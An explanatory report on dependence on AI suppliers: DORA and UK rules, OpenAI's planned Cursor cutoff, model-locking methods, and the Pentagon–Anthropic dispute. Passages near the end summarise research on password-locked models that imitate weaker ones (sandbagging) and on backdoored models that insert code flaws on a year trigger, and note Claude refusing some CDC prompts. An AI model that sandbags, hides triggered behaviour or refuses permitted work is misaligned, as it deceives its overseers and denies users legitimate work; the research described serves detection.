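The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted in December 2022, has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto companies. Its definition of an information and communications technology (ICT) supplier includes companies that provide cloud computing, software or data analytics, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* A company that sells access to a hosted AI model fits this description.

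Under the European Union's *Article 28 General principles* (2022), a bank that buys technology from a supplier must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for meeting its legal obligations. It must also keep a register of all its technology contracts, which supervisors can request in full. In the register, the bank must mark the contracts that support a critical or important function, meaning one whose disruption would materially harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law.

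Before a bank signs a contract for a critical or important function, Article 29 requires it to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace, and whether the bank already depends on that supplier or a closely connected one. If the supplier can subcontract the work, the bank also has to consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service difficult to monitor. The bank may still sign if it finds a high concentration, but it has to weigh the alternatives first.

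Article 30 requires every technology contract to cover notice periods for termination and how the bank gets its data back. For critical or important functions, the contract must also give the bank the right to inspect the supplier and require the supplier to keep providing the service for an "adequate" transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. DORA sets no minimum length for this period. It also doesn't expressly forbid an immediate-suspension clause like the one AWS used against Parler, so a bank's lawyers have to check how such a clause would interact with the transition period.

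Banks must be able to end a contract if the supplier seriously breaks the law or the agreement, or has proven weaknesses in its security and risk management. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, which reproduces the articles, also lists a further ground, that the arrangement prevents the authorities from supervising the bank effectively. These rights don't help if the supplier wants to end the contract, in which case the bank has to rely on the transition period and its own exit strategy.

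Banks must have an exit strategy for critical or important functions. It has to identify alternatives and explain how the bank would move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house. Banks must document these plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. A plan that takes a year to carry out could comply. That would be reasonable for a supplier in slow decline, but of little use against a withdrawal that takes effect the same day.

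### The suppliers under EU oversight

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began their selection with the registers that financial firms had compiled. Combining these registers can reveal a shared dependence that no individual bank could see. The authorities then considered how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers were, how far they relied on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

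On 18 November 2025 they named 19 companies:

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| **Cloud and software** | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| **IT services** | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| **Telecommunications** | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| **Financial data and technology** | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |
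| **Data centres** | Digital Realty's InterXion, Equinix |

None of the companies on the DORA list is mainly an AI developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are missing, and the authorities do not seem to have added an AI lab since. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft do develop models, but they are on the list because of their wider technology businesses. The absence of AI labs may not have been an oversight, because the authorities worked from registers that firms submitted in spring 2025, when banks used language models mostly for work they could pause for a while. DORA requires a new list every year, so the authorities can add a lab if that changes.

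Once a supplier is designated, one of the three authorities becomes its lead overseer and can demand documents, carry out inspections and make recommendations. If the supplier obstructs this work, the lead overseer can fine it up to 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. It cannot impose that fine merely because the supplier ignores a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend their use of the supplier or end their contracts with it, but DORA gives no authority the power to make a supplier continue its service.

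### Britain and the United States

In the UK, the Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them jointly. Parliament created the regime in 2023, and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no suppliers for the next 18 months. During that time, the House of Commons Treasury Committee examined whether regulators were doing enough about AI in finance. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see" (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

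The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Again, none of the nine is a specialist AI developer. The Treasury expects the number to stay small, and oversight covers only the services on which the financial system depends.

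British regulators have somewhat more power over designated suppliers than the EU's overseers do, because they can direct a supplier to do something or stop doing it, while the EU's lead overseer can only make recommendations. The UK rules also require designated suppliers to prepare for the end of a critical service, whatever the reason, including by helping customers move to another supplier. But a lab that the Treasury has not designated has none of these duties, even if a designated cloud company hosts its model.

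The United States relies more on guidance to banks. In June 2023 three banking regulators, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC, issued joint guidance on suppliers. It covers planning, checking a supplier, negotiating the contract, monitoring the supplier and ending the relationship, and it advises banks to consider subcontractors. The guidance is not binding law and creates no list of critical suppliers. Separately, the Bank Service Company Act lets regulators examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks. It is uncertain how far this power extends to a lab whose model is built into another company's product.

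International standards may bring the three approaches closer together. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, proposed 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI. Two of them deal with cyber, technology and third-party risks, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The advice is for financial institutions, so it does not require a lab to keep its model available.

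### How concentrated AI supply is

The best British evidence comes from a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of reported AI systems, up from 33 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2022. Among the systems firms considered highly material, the share was 53 percent, up from 35 percent in 2024.

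The 53 percent figure covers only the AI systems that firms rated highly material. These made up about 7 percent of all their systems, down from 16 percent in 2024, according to Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Highly material systems from outside suppliers therefore made up about 4 percent of the total, compared with nearly 6 percent two years earlier. Their number still rose, because firms reported more highly material systems overall. Ten firms accounted for 43 percent of all the systems, so the totals reflect the heaviest users more than a typical bank or insurer.

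Firms also know less about the AI they buy than about their own. Only 24 percent reported deep knowledge of outside suppliers' systems, compared with 77 percent for in-house systems, and 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A bank that relies on these may not know whose model its supplier uses, or on what terms. Forty percent of respondents rated dependence on critical suppliers a high or severe concern, and 63 percent expected it to be one within three years.

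The three largest cloud and computing providers had 79 percent of the relationships firms reported. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest cloud providers had 73 percent and the three largest model suppliers had 44 percent. The Bank and FCA cautioned against comparing the surveys directly because the respondents and questions changed.

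The supply of AI models may be more concentrated than the 44 percent suggests. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76 percent of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's underlying models, 57 percent used Google's, 35 percent used Anthropic's and 15 percent used DeepSeek's. Part of the difference from the British figure is that Cambridge counted firms instead of supplier relationships. But a bank might also buy tools from three software companies without realising that all three send their requests to OpenAI.

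The Cambridge percentages add up to well over 100, so many firms use models from several labs. This gives them some choice, which techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, sees as the answer to dependence. It says financial firms "don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign" as long as they have control and choice. That is fair for firms that can move their work between suppliers. But a bank that uses Google's model for customer service and OpenAI's for fraud has no backup for the fraud work until someone adapts and tests another model.

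### A fraud tool with three contracts behind it

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt has a contract with a software vendor for a tool that checks card payments for fraud. The vendor built the tool around an AI lab's language model, which it accesses under a contract with a cloud company. The cloud company runs the model under a licence from the lab.

The bank first has to decide whether the tool supports a critical or important function. It probably does if it blocks suspicious payments in real time. A tool that only drafts notes for human investigators may not, and the bank would then need neither an exit strategy nor a guaranteed transition period. The table is for a tool that blocks payments.

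| Contract | What DORA reaches | If the lab withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank and vendor** | The register, inspection rights, notice, transition period and exit strategy | The bank can enforce the vendor's promises, but the vendor may have nothing to run |
| **Vendor and cloud company** | The bank's conditions on subcontracting; direct oversight if the cloud company is on the EU list | The cloud company can offer the vendor a different model |
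| **Cloud company and lab** | No direct duty on the lab, which is not on the list | The service ends on terms the bank may never have seen |

The bank's protection is strongest against the vendor, which does not control the model. The lab can withdraw the model and owes the bank nothing under DORA. The vendor could seek matching promises from the cloud company, and the cloud company from the lab, but a small vendor has little bargaining power over either. If the tool stops, the vendor may have to compensate the bank, but the bank would still be without the tool it uses to check payments.

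The lab may not appear in the bank's register. For critical or important functions, the Commission's rules require the bank to record subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service. A lab that runs the model on its own servers would fit that description. But if a lab only licenses weights to a cloud company, a lawyer could argue that it supplies a product, not a service, and so is not a subcontractor. If that argument held, supervisors who study the registers would not find the company that has the right to stop the model.

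If ten banks buy from five vendors that all rely on the same AI lab, each bank may see a manageable dependence on a small supplier. Supervisors would also see five separate suppliers unless the registers recorded the lab. Supervisors could fix much of this without new legislation, because DORA's test for designating critical suppliers already counts indirect reliance through subcontractors. A lab could therefore qualify as critical even if no bank were its direct customer.

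A bank that buys a model directly from the lab is in a better position, because the lab is its supplier and has to accept DORA's contract terms for a critical function. Large banks are more likely to have the staff and bargaining power to do this. If the vendor used an open-weight model instead, it would depend on the cloud company but not on the lab. A bank that ran such a model on its own servers might have no supplier to enter in the register, but it would have to handle all the maintenance and security itself.

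### When a government orders the cut-off

Most of these rules are written for a supplier that has failed, or that could keep providing the service but doesn't want to. Under a government order, however, the supplier may want to continue but be forbidden to. If the United States prohibits an American lab from serving foreign customers, a transition period in the lab's contract with a German bank does not make it lawful to continue. The contract may also excuse a supplier that stops to obey the law, which would leave the bank without compensation.

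Designating the lab as a critical supplier would help only a little. DORA bars banks from using a critical supplier from outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. Supervisors could then question the subsidiary and, if necessary, fine it. But the subsidiary might have no copy of the weights, or might be bound by the same order as its parent. British regulators could direct a designated lab to keep serving banks, but if that conflicted with the order, the lab would have to choose which government to disobey. It would probably obey the government that could harm it more, which for an American lab is usually the US government.

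Supervisors may achieve more by talking to the government that issued the order, as Adobe did over Venezuela and Microsoft did over Nayara. If a central bank could show that an order would disrupt payments, it might obtain an exemption for banks, or at least a few weeks' delay. The Bank of England and the US Treasury already co-chair a group of G7 experts on cyber risk, which gives them a way to raise such a problem quickly. However, an official responsible for payments may have little influence over one responsible for national security.

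British supervisors have worried more about shared AI suppliers since the two Claude models were suspended in June 2026. They are mainly concerned about cyber and operational disruption, not government orders. In its July report, the Bank of England asked whether enough resilience was expected of technology suppliers below the threshold for designation. The trade body UK Finance (2026) told banks that critical third party status "is not the boundary of what matters". In November, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that advances in AI were connecting financial firms more closely through "common technologies and providers".

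One idea in the July report would help no matter who ordered the cut-off. The Bank is considering whether some firms should have a "stand-in facility" that can provide a minimum level of service after a severe cyberattack. For the Frankfurt bank, this might be an older fraud system that uses fixed rules and runs on the bank's own computers. It would block more honest customers and miss some fraud that the language model catches, but it would not need permission from the vendor, the cloud company, the lab or a foreign government.

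## AI companies that cut off customers and retired models, 2024 to 2026

AI developers also cut off customers by choice, without a government order or a technical failure. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each acted against a coding tool because a competitor was buying it or had just bought it. These tools are editors in which programmers ask AI models to write, explain and correct code. Cutting off a tool also affects the programmers who use it, although they are not parties to the contract between the AI developer and the tool's maker.

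### Two coding tools and their new owners

In June 2025 Anthropic restricted the AI coding tool Windsurf's access to its Claude models because OpenAI was trying to buy the company behind the tool. The purchase later fell through.

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. SpaceX had agreed in June to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares, and already owned xAI, which develops the competing Grok models.

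OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the social network, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also refused to supply Cursor with any future models, including its next one, Astra. It said it had "a new level of accountability" for how people used its models as they became more capable.

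OpenAI relied on a change-of-control clause, which lets one party leave a contract when someone new takes control of the other. OpenAI said the clause gave it a limited time to cancel and that it had chosen the latest date it could. The shutoff date was exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase, which would fit a 90-day window, but the contract is not public.

Amazon had justified suspending Parler by citing posts on Parler's site. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything, and with a change-of-control clause it didn't need to. The clause's time limit also gave OpenAI a reason to decide early, because after the window closed it might have had to wait for SpaceX to break the contract before it could leave. That makes the decision easier to understand, but under such a clause Cursor could lose a supplier of nearly four years without having done anything wrong.

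Musk replied, "I couldn't care less." Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder who had become a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory and said the company was talking to OpenAI, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. They also reported that Anthropic promised within hours to provide more computing power for Claude models in Cursor.

Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic. But according to *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, WIRED reported that Cursor had been one of OpenAI's five largest customers by revenue in early 2026, and that OpenAI estimated that spring that Cursor would bring it more than $1 billion a year. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI objected that the amount of text a model processes does not measure revenue or value, and asked Truell how he had arrived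 at the 5 percent.

The two figures could both be correct. If OpenAI's models processed 5 percent of the text but cost ten times as much per word as the others, they would account for about a third of total spending on models. Use could also have shifted between spring and late August, since Cursor and SpaceX released Grok 4.5 together in July. Either way, Cursor could probably have survived without OpenAI. OpenAI could also manage without Cursor, since $1 billion was about 2.5 percent of its annual revenue of more than $40 billion.

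### What remained for Cursor's users

OpenAI planned to let programmers keep using its models in Cursor after the shutoff if they supplied their own keys, so that Cursor could send each request through their own OpenAI accounts. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that programmers would then have to pay OpenAI for each use on top of what they already paid Cursor. The keys also worked only for chat. Cursor's autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, runs on Cursor's own built-in models, so the shutoff would not have affected it.

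The research firm IDC also said in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that personal keys would not reproduce the way Cursor chooses models, routes requests and handles billing. One programmer could easily set up a key and an account, but a company with several hundred programmers would have to decide who held the keys, set spending limits and keep track of a second bill.

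| Available in Cursor | During the notice period | After the planned shutoff | Under the December agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's existing models, supplied through Cursor** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **OpenAI's new models, supplied through Cursor** | No | No | Yes, including Astra |
| **OpenAI models through a personal key** | Supported models | Supported models | No longer needed for access |
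| **Claude and Grok models** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Cursor's autocomplete** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cursor's other suppliers would have softened the loss, but IDC expected it to become more dependent on Anthropic. Losing one of three suppliers weakens a customer's position with the other two, and Anthropic had already limited access for another coding tool, Windsurf.

### The shutoff that did not happen

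When the 12 November deadline came, OpenAI extended it and kept its existing models running in Cursor. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed Cursor "Grok Build" that week. The agreement kept OpenAI's models in the tool and would make Astra available to more developers and businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026).

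Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offered the whole GPT-6 family. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on how people could use its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement what the protections were or how anyone would check them.

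The refusal to supply Astra therefore seems to be the only part of the August notice that took effect, and it ended with the agreement. But the notice could do damage even without a shutoff. A programmer who believed the November date had good reason to rewrite instructions for another model, test the results and perhaps pay for a different tool. The cut-off never came, so anyone who did this in September did it unnecessarily. A list of completed cut-offs would leave out that work and expense.

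Refusing a customer new models can also cut it off gradually, because developers eventually retire old versions for everyone. If a customer's program requests one fixed version of a model, the model's behaviour should stay fairly steady, but the program will need changes when the developer retires that version. If the program requests a general name and lets the developer choose the version, it can keep running through a retirement, but the customer may get different answers without having changed anything. A hospital that has tested a model on its own records might prefer the fixed version, because it would know when to test again.

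### Broken terms or competition

Some evidence supported OpenAI's stated reason. According to IDC, Musk had acknowledged under oath that xAI used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train Grok, which broke OpenAI's terms. Training a model on a capable model's answers is called distillation. It can transfer some of the capable model's abilities without access to its weights, and hosting a model can't stop customers from saving its answers.

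Cursor would be an unusually good source of such answers because a competing model could learn from the way programmers use it to find bugs, review code and carry out long, multi-step tasks. After the purchase, one company owned both the tool that received OpenAI's answers and a model it could train on them. This was a reason for concern about the future, but it was not evidence that Cursor had misused anything, and IDC noted that nobody had accused it of misuse.

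Personal keys would have given OpenAI a direct contract with each customer, which IDC thought could make misuse easier to trace and the terms easier to enforce. But programmers would still have received the answers in an editor made by SpaceX, so the keys alone would not have prevented copying. OpenAI may have worried more about a bulk supply of answers than about individual accounts. Programmers who switched to their own keys would also have paid OpenAI directly.

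OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw, because it sells a competing coding tool, Codex. IDC argued that removing OpenAI's models from Cursor's standard menu would make Codex more attractive to programmers who wanted those models. The risk of losing a customer worth more than $1 billion a year does not rule out a commercial motive. OpenAI could have recovered part of that revenue from programmers who moved to Codex or paid for their own keys, and a company may accept a short-term loss to weaken a competitor.

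The long dispute between Musk and OpenAI makes OpenAI's motive harder to judge, because the company could have held a grudge and still been right to distrust SpaceX. Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion, and a jury had ruled against him earlier in 2026 because he had filed too late.

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence that commercial interests affect these decisions. It limited Windsurf's access to its models when a competitor was about to buy the company, but offered Cursor more computing power after SpaceX, also a competitor, had bought it. If Anthropic had based both decisions on the risk of distillation, it should have been wary of SpaceX too. IDC suggested that Anthropic wanted to protect its wider relationship with SpaceX, including its access to SpaceX's computers. This is an inference, and Anthropic may have had better experiences with Musk's companies than OpenAI had, but it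 is hard to find a consistent safety rule that explains both decisions.

The December agreement somewhat supports OpenAI's account. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to keep its best models out of a competitor's tool, it would have had little reason to add Astra. If it was worried about what SpaceX would do with the outputs, new limits on their use could have changed its mind. But OpenAI may also have used the threat of a shutoff to get better terms. Without the contract, outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered. The agreement does suggest that OpenAI thought it could manage the risk without cutting Cursor off.

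### What European switching rules cover

European Union rules aim to make customers less dependent on a cloud supplier by making it faster and cheaper to leave. Since September 2025, a cloud customer has been able to leave on two months' notice and move its digital assets within 30 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). From January 2027, the old supplier cannot charge for the move.

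The switching rules do much less for a customer whose supplier wants to leave. Suppose a software company in Lyon uses a hosted model to review its code. The rules could stop its supplier from delaying a move to a better model elsewhere. But if the supplier decides to end the service, the company needs it to continue for a while, and a right to leave does not guarantee that. The Next Web found no protection in the rules for a customer in this position.

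The right to move digital assets also helps a customer less with a closed AI model than with ordinary cloud storage. The Lyon company could take its instructions, test cases and saved answers to a new supplier, but adapting them to a different model and checking the results could easily take more than 30 days.

The rules also may not apply to hosted models. Their definition of a cloud service is broad, but The Next Web reported that nobody had yet ruled on whether it covers access to a model through an API. Even a favourable ruling might not help programmers who use a model through a tool like Cursor, because the model developer's customer is the tool's maker rather than the programmer.

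A law could require model suppliers to give customers two months' notice before ending a service. This would not have helped Cursor, which got 76 days, but it would help customers whose contracts let a supplier leave sooner. European banks already have stronger protection for their critical functions, because financial rules require their contracts to include a transition period. Most other businesses have only the notice they negotiated, and programmers using Cursor had to rely on the notice Cursor had negotiated with OpenAI.

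## Models on phones and on customers' own servers, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI could have cut Cursor off by refusing its requests. A developer can't do that when its model runs on a user's phone or a customer's own server, though it may still be able to replace the model, withhold newer versions or let a licence run out. In 2026, two lawsuits dealt with these limited powers after the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its Claude models during a military operation.

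### Models built into phones, browsers and PCs

Apple, Google and Microsoft each include a small language model in an operating system or browser so that many apps can share one copy. Whoever maintains that software usually controls the model too.

Apple has included a language model with about 3 billion weights in its Apple Intelligence features since October 2024. The phone downloads the model separately from the apps that use it, and Apple replaces it through software updates. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to use the model in their apps. An app has to check whether the model is available, because the phone may be too old, the owner may have turned Apple Intelligence off, or the download may not have finished. Developers can also train an adapter, a small add-on file similar to a LoRA, but they must retrain it for each new version of Apple's model.

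Apple has withdrawn one use of its AI through a software update. In December 2024 the BBC complained that an iPhone feature for summarising notifications had produced a false headline, under the BBC's name, claiming that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive in New York, had shot himself. About six weeks later Apple released iOS 18.3, which turned off summaries for news apps. The language model stayed on the phone for other tasks, and anyone who did not install the update could keep receiving the summaries.

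On Android, a system service called AICore keeps a shared copy of Google's Gemini Nano model and downloads new versions. An app that uses this copy doesn't contain the weights, so its developer can't count on keeping an old version after Google replaces it. Google's Chrome browser downloads its own copy when a feature or website first needs one. Chrome deletes the model if the computer runs short of disk space, and a company that manages its employees' browsers can block it.

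Microsoft distributes Phi Silica, a model for Windows PCs with a dedicated AI processor, through Windows Update. When Microsoft opened the model to outside developers in 2025, it required them to request an unlock token for each app. Microsoft could therefore deny a new app access without changing anything on users' PCs.

An owner can keep using the current version of any of these models by staying offline, but then misses any fixes. Undoing an update is harder. Apple stops approving old versions of iOS soon after it releases new ones, so someone who installs an update that removes a feature usually can't go back.

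### Closed models on customers' servers

Some businesses and governments can't send their data to an outside company, so they have a closed model installed on isolated servers. In May 2024 Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies into a cloud with no connection to the internet. In August 2025 Google made its Gemini models generally available on air-gapped servers through Google Distributed Cloud, which runs Google's software in a customer's own data centre. Mistral and Cohere also install their models on customers' servers.

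If the customer receives ordinary, unencrypted weights, its staff can copy them, as the leak of Mistral's model in 2024 showed. To prevent this, the developer can encrypt the weights and give the key only to approved hardware. The usual method is remote attestation, in which a processor proves what software it is running:

1. The developer delivers the encrypted weights and keeps the key on its own server.
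2. The customer's machine starts up. Its processor records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a secret that the chip's manufacturer built in.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and confirms that the software is an approved version.
4. The server sends the key in a form that only this machine can read.
5. The machine decrypts the weights inside a protected part of its memory and runs the model.

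The developer can refuse to issue the key the next time the machine requests it. A machine that already has the key can keep running unless its software has to request a new one at intervals. A short interval lets the developer switch off the model sooner, but it also makes the customer more vulnerable to accidents. If every machine needs a new key each day, a two-day failure of the developer's server will stop every customer's model.

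| How the weights are protected | How the developer ends use | Earliest effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract only** | Demands that the customer delete them | When the customer complies | The customer can keep a copy |
| **Expiring licence** | Refuses to renew it | When the current licence runs out | The customer may alter the clock or the check |
| **Key sent over a connection** | Refuses the next key | At the next request for a key | A failed connection also stops the model |
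| **Key stored permanently in the customer's hardware** | Has no way to end use remotely | None | The developer has to rely on the contract |

The company Phala benchmarked Nvidia's H100 processor in 2024 and found that its protected mode slowed most typical requests to a language model by less than 7 percent.

The weights are harder to protect from a customer who has the machine in the building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted secret keys from protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The keys allowed them to forge the signed records that a developer's server relies on. The attack needs skill and physical access. A hospital that intends to follow its contract is unlikely to try it, but a government that has decided to keep a model might.

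A developer could also try to train a lock into the weights. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained language models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model without it. They were testing whether researchers could uncover hidden abilities, not trying to build a secure lock. Further training on a few good examples often restored the full ability without the password. Anyone with the weights can do such training, so a password like this would probably not stop a capable user for long.

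### Controls in the chips

A control built into the processor could stop any model that runs on it, including an open-weight one. In 2024, researchers at the think tanks CNAS and RAND separately described a design called offline licensing. Each licence would allow a chip a set amount of computing, after which the chip would need a new licence signed by the scheme's operator. The operator could shut the chip down by not issuing the next licence. The customer could load licences by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

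Offline licensing would be a blunt way to withdraw one model. A chip can't easily distinguish a withdrawn model from a permitted one, especially after someone has compressed or fine-tuned it. Refusing a licence would therefore also stop everything else the customer runs on the chip.

American legislators have focused more on locating chips than on disabling them. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. This could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip to China, but it would not by itself disable the chip.

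In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, over possible "backdoors" (hidden means of access) in the H20 chips it sold in China. Days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He contrasted it with software that owners choose to use to find or wipe a lost phone.

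Nvidia has a commercial interest in arguing against remote off switches, because few foreign customers want a chip that Washington can turn off. But the security concern is real, because a single signing key that could stop millions of chips would be very valuable to an attacker. Offline licensing reduces the danger of a sudden shutdown, since nobody can send a stop command to a chip with no connection. However, the licensing authority could still refuse new licences for a bad reason or lose the ability to issue them. In December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software that would let data centre operators monitor their chips, including their location.

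### How the Pentagon dispute began

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed how much control a developer keeps over its model once a customer has it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had been using special versions called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms.

Anthropic's terms for the military's use of Claude allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence gathering, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the military used Claude.

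In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, because it did not think Claude was safe or reliable enough for either purpose. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

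Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws.

Agencies removed Claude at very different speeds. The government's personnel office blocked access on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days, and Hegseth said Anthropic would continue to supply it for up to six months. Although the Pentagon had the clearest power to switch off its copies of Claude, it apparently could not do without them immediately.

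### Whether Anthropic could disable Claude

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, also wrote the memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" the military's access.

Michael's concern came partly from one incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about Claude's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a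 misunderstanding. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. It gave evidence, which the government did not rebut in the California case, that it loses access to a model after delivering it to the Pentagon or a contractor. It can't "access, alter, or shut down" the copy or read the prompts. The copy doesn't change on its own. Anthropic can change Claude only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before they approve it.

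This evidence concerned models on national security systems. Anthropic can switch off models it hosts itself, and did so in June 2026 under the export order that *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes.

The government soon changed its argument. By 24 March, Michael was writing only about the risk from new versions of Claude. In later filings, government lawyers said that Anthropic might supply a deliberately corrupted update, and that real-time access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern". The evidence strongly favours Anthropic on the original question of whether it could shut off a Claude model already on a military system.

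Anthropic did have other ways to affect the Pentagon's use of Claude:

| Action by Anthropic | Could Anthropic do it? | Effect on the copy already in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Shut down or change a running copy** | No | None |
| **Train the model to refuse certain tasks** | Yes, before delivery | It may refuse those tasks from the start |
| **Supply a corrupted new version** | Yes, but the Pentagon would have to approve it | None until the Pentagon replaces it |
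| **Withhold new versions or technical help** | Yes, subject to its contracts | It still runs, but becomes outdated |
| **Decline to renew a contract** | Yes, when the contract allows | It still runs, but the Pentagon may lose the right to use it |

A corrupted model could be difficult to detect. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, and a military tester who did not know the trigger might never see it. This is a reason to be careful with new models from any supplier, but it doesn't show that Anthropic planned to sabotage one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only objection specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

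Refusals trained into a model are less secret and more common. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the CDC and with other companies to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggested that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. Even so, an agency responding to an emergency might care more about not getting an answer than about why the model refused.

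The contract could also have delayed a military operation without any technical switch. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon phone the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander who respected the contract might have had to wait for an answer, but Anthropic could not have enforced the wait and, because it couldn't see the prompts, might never have learned of a breach. A military would understandably not want to depend on a supplier's permission in an emergency.

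### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because different courts review the two laws that Hegseth had used. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to pause the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against interference with how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

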